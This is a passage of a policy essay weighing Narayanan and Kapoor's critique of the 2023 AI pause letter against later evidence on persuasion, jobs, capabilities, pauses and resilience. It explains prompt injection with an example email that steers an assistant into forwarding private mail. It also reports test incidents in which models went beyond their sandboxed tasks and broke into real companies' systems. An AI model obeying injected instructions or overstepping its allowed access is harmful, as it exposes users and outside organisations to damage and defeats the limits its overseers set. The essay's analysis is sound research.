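Experiments on persuasion are a more serious challenge, because they suggest that AI can improve propaganda as well as make it cheaper. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The conversations shifted people's opinions more than a short written message did. Personalizing the conversations, which Narayanan and Kapoor had worried about in their essay on the LLaMA leak, made little difference. The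 models persuaded mainly by packing their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

These results don't refute the point about distribution. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people to talk to a chatbot, and a propagandist would have to find another way to get people to talk to one.

However, a propagandist may not need to build a chatbot, because people already consult the popular ones. NPR reports that campaigns and influence operations are writing material for chatbots to repeat. The study of voting answers found that when researchers asked about attacks on a candidate, chatbots generally drew on less trustworthy sources. Euronews covers a case of this problem in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).

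So far chatbots seem to filter propaganda better than search engines do. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time on average. It and Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026) both report that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge it. A year earlier NewsGuard's own monitor had found that leading chatbots returned false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% the year before, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready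 to brief American voters* (2026). The two tests differ too much to show a trend.

Distributing disinformation still looks harder than producing it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim has held up. But their contrast between malicious propaganda and careless reliance on chatbots has not, because a falsehood planted for a chatbot to repeat involves both. It works only if the reader trusts the chatbot's answer.

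### Jobs, and who holds the power

Mass unemployment has not arrived, but AI may be reducing employment among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examined records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. The end of a hiring boom in technology could explain some of this, although the pattern also appeared outside technology firms.

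Humlum and Vestergaard found much less in Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and detected no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. Both results can be true, because firms can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. Both studies predate the agents of 2026, which can carry out long tasks on their own, so they are a poor guide to how those agents will affect employment.

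We would expect effects in software first. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Writing code is one step in producing software that people want, and when it gets faster, other steps, such as reviewing the code and deciding what to build, limit how much gets produced.

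Narayanan made a general argument of this kind in a July 2026 lecture to machine learning researchers in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He relied on a framework that he and Kapoor call AI as normal technology, which separates inventing a capability from making useful products and from their slow spread through the economy. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to reorganize buildings and work around them. He compares AI to the industrial revolution and does not use "normal" to mean minor.

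From this he concluded that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Even if a system can do every task in a job, customers still have to trust it and it has to fit into organizations and laws, and the job changes in the meantime. He and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work directing and checking AI. Narayanan allowed that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, might break the historical pattern.

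The best reply is *AI is not a normal technology*, by the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), which answers the framework rather than the lecture. The blogger argues that if AI can do everything better than a person, and whatever does a job better ends up doing it, then AI will also take any new jobs that automation creates, until none are left for people. That includes the job of directing other AI systems. Earlier machines left people something else to do because each was good at only a few things. People might still pay extra for things made by humans, but theahura thinks this would support very little of the economy.

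This is a good answer to anyone who says that new jobs have always appeared before. Its weak premise is that the better worker always gets the job. The law may require a human doctor or judge, and if computing power is scarce, it may be more profitable to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. Neither point guarantees good wages. Narayanan's argument is mostly about speed, while this one has no timetable, so work could still disappear even if that took decades.

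In 2023 the post treated the automation of all jobs as a fantasy that flattered the industry. Three years later, in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) described it as the industry's plan, writing that the dominant program in Silicon Valley is "almost entirely" about automating human labor. They think attempts to automate all of it are unpromising on technical and economic grounds, but they no longer treat the ambition as a distraction from the real problem.

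Their essay also contains a new example of the shift in power that the post predicted. To train AI models, companies want step-by-step records of how people do their jobs, and Unger and Narayanan accuse Meta of studying its own employees to replace them. This resembles the artists' complaint of 2023, except that an employer can ask for the records as part of the job.

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, but Anthropic was still exposed because it had kept a library of pirated copies. The settlement therefore compensates authors for piracy but does not address most of the post's complaint, that companies may profit from people's work without asking them.

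Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a subtler change than mass unemployment, and their forecast describes the period to 2026 better than the Institute's question about automating all the jobs. This is a modest success, because the Institute gave no date for such automation.

### Agents in the wrong place

Narayanan and Kapoor were most farsighted about security. They predicted in AI Snake Oil that new capabilities and risks would come mainly from connecting language models to other software. Developers have since built agents, which are models connected to tools for actions such as sending mail or running code.

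An agent that reads text from strangers is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them. This works because the model receives its owner's request and the web page or email it is handling as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from material to be read. If an email tells the assistant to forward the owner's private messages, the model may follow that instruction.

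Developers can train models to resist injected instructions, but training only makes the models less likely to obey them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that developers may never fully remove the weakness. Programmers learned to stop SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands separate from data. Language models have no equivalent separation, so the Centre advised designers to limit what a misdirected system can do. This supports the post's two main points, that the vulnerability was real and that it didn't depend on a leap in capabilities.

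In the most striking incidents of 2026, AI models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed four such cases involving Claude models between July and September. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic blamed both its own staff and the models. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

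Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly call this a security failure. People connected a powerful tool to the wrong network, and a security engineer would recommend the same obvious remedies for any dangerous software, such as properly isolated test systems and tighter permissions. The tool harmed real organizations, and it did not have to be superhuman to do so.

But the Institute can also cite these incidents as support. The models went beyond what their developers wanted while pursuing a goal the developers had set, without any outsider hijacking them. That is the basic mechanism in many accounts of how people could lose control of AI. The post had also said that security risks needed no leap in capabilities, but these incidents did need one, since a model as weak as GPT-4 would have been much less likely to get into any system.

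I think the Institute was closer to right about what went wrong, but only if we keep the scale in mind. An AI system that behaves recklessly in a test is far from one that takes over a civilization. The post put "long-term existential risks" and "near-term security risks" under separate headings, and the incidents make that separation hard to maintain.

### Did the Institute exaggerate?

Narayanan and Kapoor accused the Institute of depicting language models as "much more powerful than they really are". The letter's phrase "human-competitive at general tasks" was a generous description of GPT-4, but it has proved a far better guide to where the technology was going than their scornful post suggested.

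The nonprofit METR measures AI progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks, mostly in software, that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. The horizon was about five minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for the best model of March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

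The exact figures are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But even 12 hours is more than a hundred times GPT-4's horizon, and no plausible correction would eliminate that progress.

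The open-ended tasks that METR's time horizons leave out matter more than the tasks they cover. Developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and progress has been fastest there. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

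Narayanan and Kapoor were too dismissive about capability, but their claims about its effects were better supported. They objected in 2023 that exam results are a poor measure of real-world usefulness, and the gap between code written and software released is a newer version of that problem. METR's figures are compatible with Narayanan's view that the economy will change slowly.

That position is hardest to hold if AI speeds up AI research, the exception Narayanan made in Seoul. Research inside an AI company doesn't have to wait for customers or regulators. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from this that AI able to replace a company's human researchers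 would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence was open to more than one reading. A doubled pace of research is not yet the runaway process Narayanan had in mind, but it is the kind of evidence that would count against his view, and there was very little such evidence in 2023.

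## Whether a pause could work, and what the authors propose instead

Narayanan and Kapoor thought that even people who shared the Institute's fears should want a different remedy. They believed that limiting who builds or holds language models, an approach they called containment, could not make the models safe.

### Why they expected containment to fail

In AI Snake Oil, they start by arguing that language models were orders of magnitude cheaper to build than nuclear weapons and quickly getting cheaper, and that too many people already knew how to build them.

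They also thought the Institute was focusing on the wrong part of the technology. Over the previous six months, developers had gained more from chaining models together and connecting them to other software than from making them bigger. If new risks were going to come from thousands of applications, halting the training of larger models would not address them.

Their last point was about compression, which shrinks a model so that it runs on modest hardware. A 4-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air, and Narayanan and Kapoor put its abilities in the same class as those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Once people have copied a file that small, nobody can withdraw all the copies.

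The vivid laptop example has little to do with the letter, because the Institute wanted to stop the training of models stronger than GPT-4 and didn't ask anyone to give up a weaker one. The point about applications was half right. Agents did come from connecting models to tools, but the agents of 2026 also depend on models far more capable than GPT-4, and a pause in training might have postponed those models. Cost and know-how are more serious obstacles to a pause, and they grow the longer it lasts, because more and more groups have to take part.

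Narayanan and Kapoor propose treating AI as a matter of product safety and consumer protection, with rules that would differ between search engines, personal assistants, medical tools and other products. A regulator might ask the maker of a medical chatbot how often the chatbot gets a diagnosis wrong, and the maker of a personal assistant how well the assistant resists prompt injection. Officials can do this without first agreeing on whether machines might take over the world.

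However, product rules only cover harm from products. When AI models broke into outside companies' systems during the 2026 tests, the victims weren't customers, and the harm came from testing rather than from anything on sale. Consumer protection would also do little about a criminal who downloads a model and runs it privately.

### The Institute's answers

The Future of Life Institute replied to doubts about feasibility in its FAQ of 31 March 2023, mainly by saying that the pause covered only the largest training runs, which very few companies could carry out. It believed that these companies would like a pause but felt they had to keep up with one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. This deals with much of the nuclear comparison, because training the most powerful new models takes a data center that inspectors can find, even if nobody can control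 a model that runs on a laptop.

The Institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run to decide whether it counted. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* supports this, arguing that training computation corresponds to performance, with occasional surprising leaps. Governments have since used such thresholds. President Biden's executive order required reports on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act applies extra scrutiny from 10^25. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that computation costs money, so developers have a reason to use less of it even without regulation. As they find ways to do more with less, a fixed threshold catches fewer of the models it was meant for. This is a large problem for a rule that has to last a decade, though a minor one for a six-month pause.

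The Institute offered the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, as a precedent. Scientists had halted some experiments because of possible hazards, and at Asilomar they agreed on which to prohibit and how to do the rest safely. The field then flourished, so researchers can stop voluntarily and resume under better rules. But the biologists of 1975 were mostly academics who depended on public grants, and they weren't racing to sell a product to millions of people.

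### Withholding a model and delaying the next one

People on both sides often confuse whether anyone can stop an existing ability from spreading with whether anyone can slow the development of new ones. A case from October 2026 helps separate the two questions.

Software developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. An attacker can study the fix to find the flaw, then attack people who don't have the update yet. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM 5.3, so no government can now withdraw that ability.

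The Firefox attacks will also get cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the attacks follow that average, one that costs $1,000 now will cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, which would still cut the price to between $100 and $200 within a year. These are the costs of running a model, not training one. They support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that abilities spread once somebody has them, but they are weaker evidence about how many groups could afford to create them.

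Now take a hacking ability that no model has yet, and suppose the leading companies would reach it in June 2027. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. If that gap stayed the same, three possible measures would have these effects:

| Measure | Ability first exists | Anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies withhold the finished model | June 2027 | December 2027 or January 2028 |
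| Leading companies pause for six months | December 2027 | December 2027 or January 2028 |
| All developers pause for six months | December 2027 | June or July 2028 |

Withholding the model gives defenders about half a year to use it before attackers get an equivalent. If only the leading companies pause, the ability first appears later, but defenders lose that head start because the developers of open-weight models keep working. Everyone gets more time only if those developers pause too. They might slow down anyway, since they learn a good deal from the leading companies.

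The Institute had said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but the margin now looks narrow. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A six-month American pause would, on average, leave a lead of about one month.

### Did companies lock their models down?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the letter's exaggerations would probably lead companies to lock down their models even more, making risks harder for outsiders to study. But people can now download far stronger models than they could in 2023. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which scaling01 (2026) describes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* as the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12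 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose.

*The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight models of 2026 were about four months behind the best closed ones, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

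The leading American companies keep their best models closed, and in April 2026 Anthropic went further by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

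This doesn't fit the prediction well. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what the model could do, not because an open letter had exaggerated its abilities, and the public had a similar model about two months later. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about outside scrutiny has held up better, since Anthropic could still decide how much of METR's evidence about its research the public would see.

### A six-week delay

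By late 2026 a leading company had tried a small slowdown of its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development in September, as Lotz (2026) recalls in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision.

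Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very rapid progress, estimated that it would barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median delay of two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates it.

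Both can be right, because a company can lose valuable time to its rivals without slowing the whole field much. Anthropic's researchers also kept working on a smaller scale, and whatever they learned in those weeks could improve the postponed run. The pause proposed in the letter would likewise have stopped the largest training runs while other research continued. Six months at every laboratory would have slowed the field more than six weeks at one, but probably by much less than six months. Forecasters who want a slowdown have thus lent some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a pause on large models would miss much of what drives progress.

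A different sort of delay may work better. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout a period of rapidly accelerating progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, but the reasoning is plausible, because a waiting period interrupts the process by which each AI model speeds up work on the next.

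### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Five months later they gave their newsletter the same name and announced, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), that they would write less about present and near-term effects and more about the medium-term future. This was a striking change from their reply to the pause letter, which had called for concentrating on the present.

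Their essay groups export controls, licenses for building powerful models and bans on open weights under the name nonproliferation. It repeats the 2023 argument that such measures are hard to enforce and adds that they are brittle. If safety depends on only a few companies having the technology, one theft of a model's weights can undo it. A market with few models also creates shared weaknesses. Similarly, worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

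Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage no matter who has the technology. Their proposals include early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They would guard against biological attacks by strengthening controls on dangerous materials and equipment, which an attacker needs whether or not an AI supplied the instructions.

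Most of these measures would help even if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about AI. They acknowledge an exception: promoting competition and open model releases makes sense if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and change course if the evidence changed. That assumes governments would notice in time, and even then nobody could take back the weights already released.

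In May 2026 they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary government powers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that nuclear controls worked, to the extent they did, because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, they say, and nonproliferation can delay its spread by "a few months" at most. They dismiss the possibility of a bottleneck too quickly, since training a frontier model takes a great many advanced chips, and they themselves consider chip export controls a modest, reasonable way to keep a national lead.

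A delay of a few months can also be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. It helps large software makers more than schools, hospitals or small government agencies. Their own plan also has a feasibility problem. They admit that resilience requires many public bodies to work well together, which the US government does badly, and that there had been no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support.

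### A line at self-improvement

In a September 2026 Substack note, Narayanan proposed a limit on AI development itself. He was responding to an Anthropic chart on the automation of its work, which he didn't think implied an intelligence explosion. Even if AI does every task that people can specify, he expects people to remain essential for the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He thinks this human bottleneck is good because it leaves people enough points at which to oversee the process.

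Fully autonomous recursive self-improvement would remove it. Narayanan wrote that such a closed loop is "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than compute thresholds or superintelligence. In 2023 he and Kapoor wanted to regulate applications. But AI systems building their successors would do so inside a company, perhaps long before it sold anything, so product rules would come too late.

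Amodei also wants the law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so a prominent critic of the pause letter and the head of a leading AI company now agree on one thing developers shouldn't do. But it is hard to say where full recursive self-improvement begins. Companies have used AI for years to write code and make their chips run more efficiently, and Amodei describes a broad spectrum between such routine help and a model that builds its successor alone. His waiting period is meant to draw a line without defining the end point.

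On 10 November Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani founded a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe resilience as the most neglected defense against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They also plan to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement by giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

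### The case for a much longer slowdown

People who want to slow AI down have largely moved on from the 2023 letter's call for a pause of at least six months. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. But such a ban needs a workable definition of superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept incoherent.

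The AI Futures Project offered a more detailed plan in July 2026. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States and China. Companies in several countries would advance slowly and disclose everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, said it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

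The group thinks the effort is necessary because, as Lifland explains, researchers probably need many years, not one or two, to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and the American lead over China is far shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing. This addresses the objection that a country can't gain much time by pausing alone, but the plan depends on a deal that may never come.

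Advocates of a slowdown also have a good reply to the argument for resilience. A society can recover and learn from a computer worm or a failed product, but not from a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk, and a single failure there could do enormous harm. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that screening synthetic DNA orders would help against any attacker, with or without AI. It would, but governments need time to set up screening, and a slowdown could give them some.

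The plan to wait until 2040 is most vulnerable to Narayanan and Kapoor's original point about cost. Inspectors can monitor frontier training as long as it requires large data centers. Over 14 years, better methods and cheaper hardware could allow far more groups to do the same training, and the agreement would have to cover them too.
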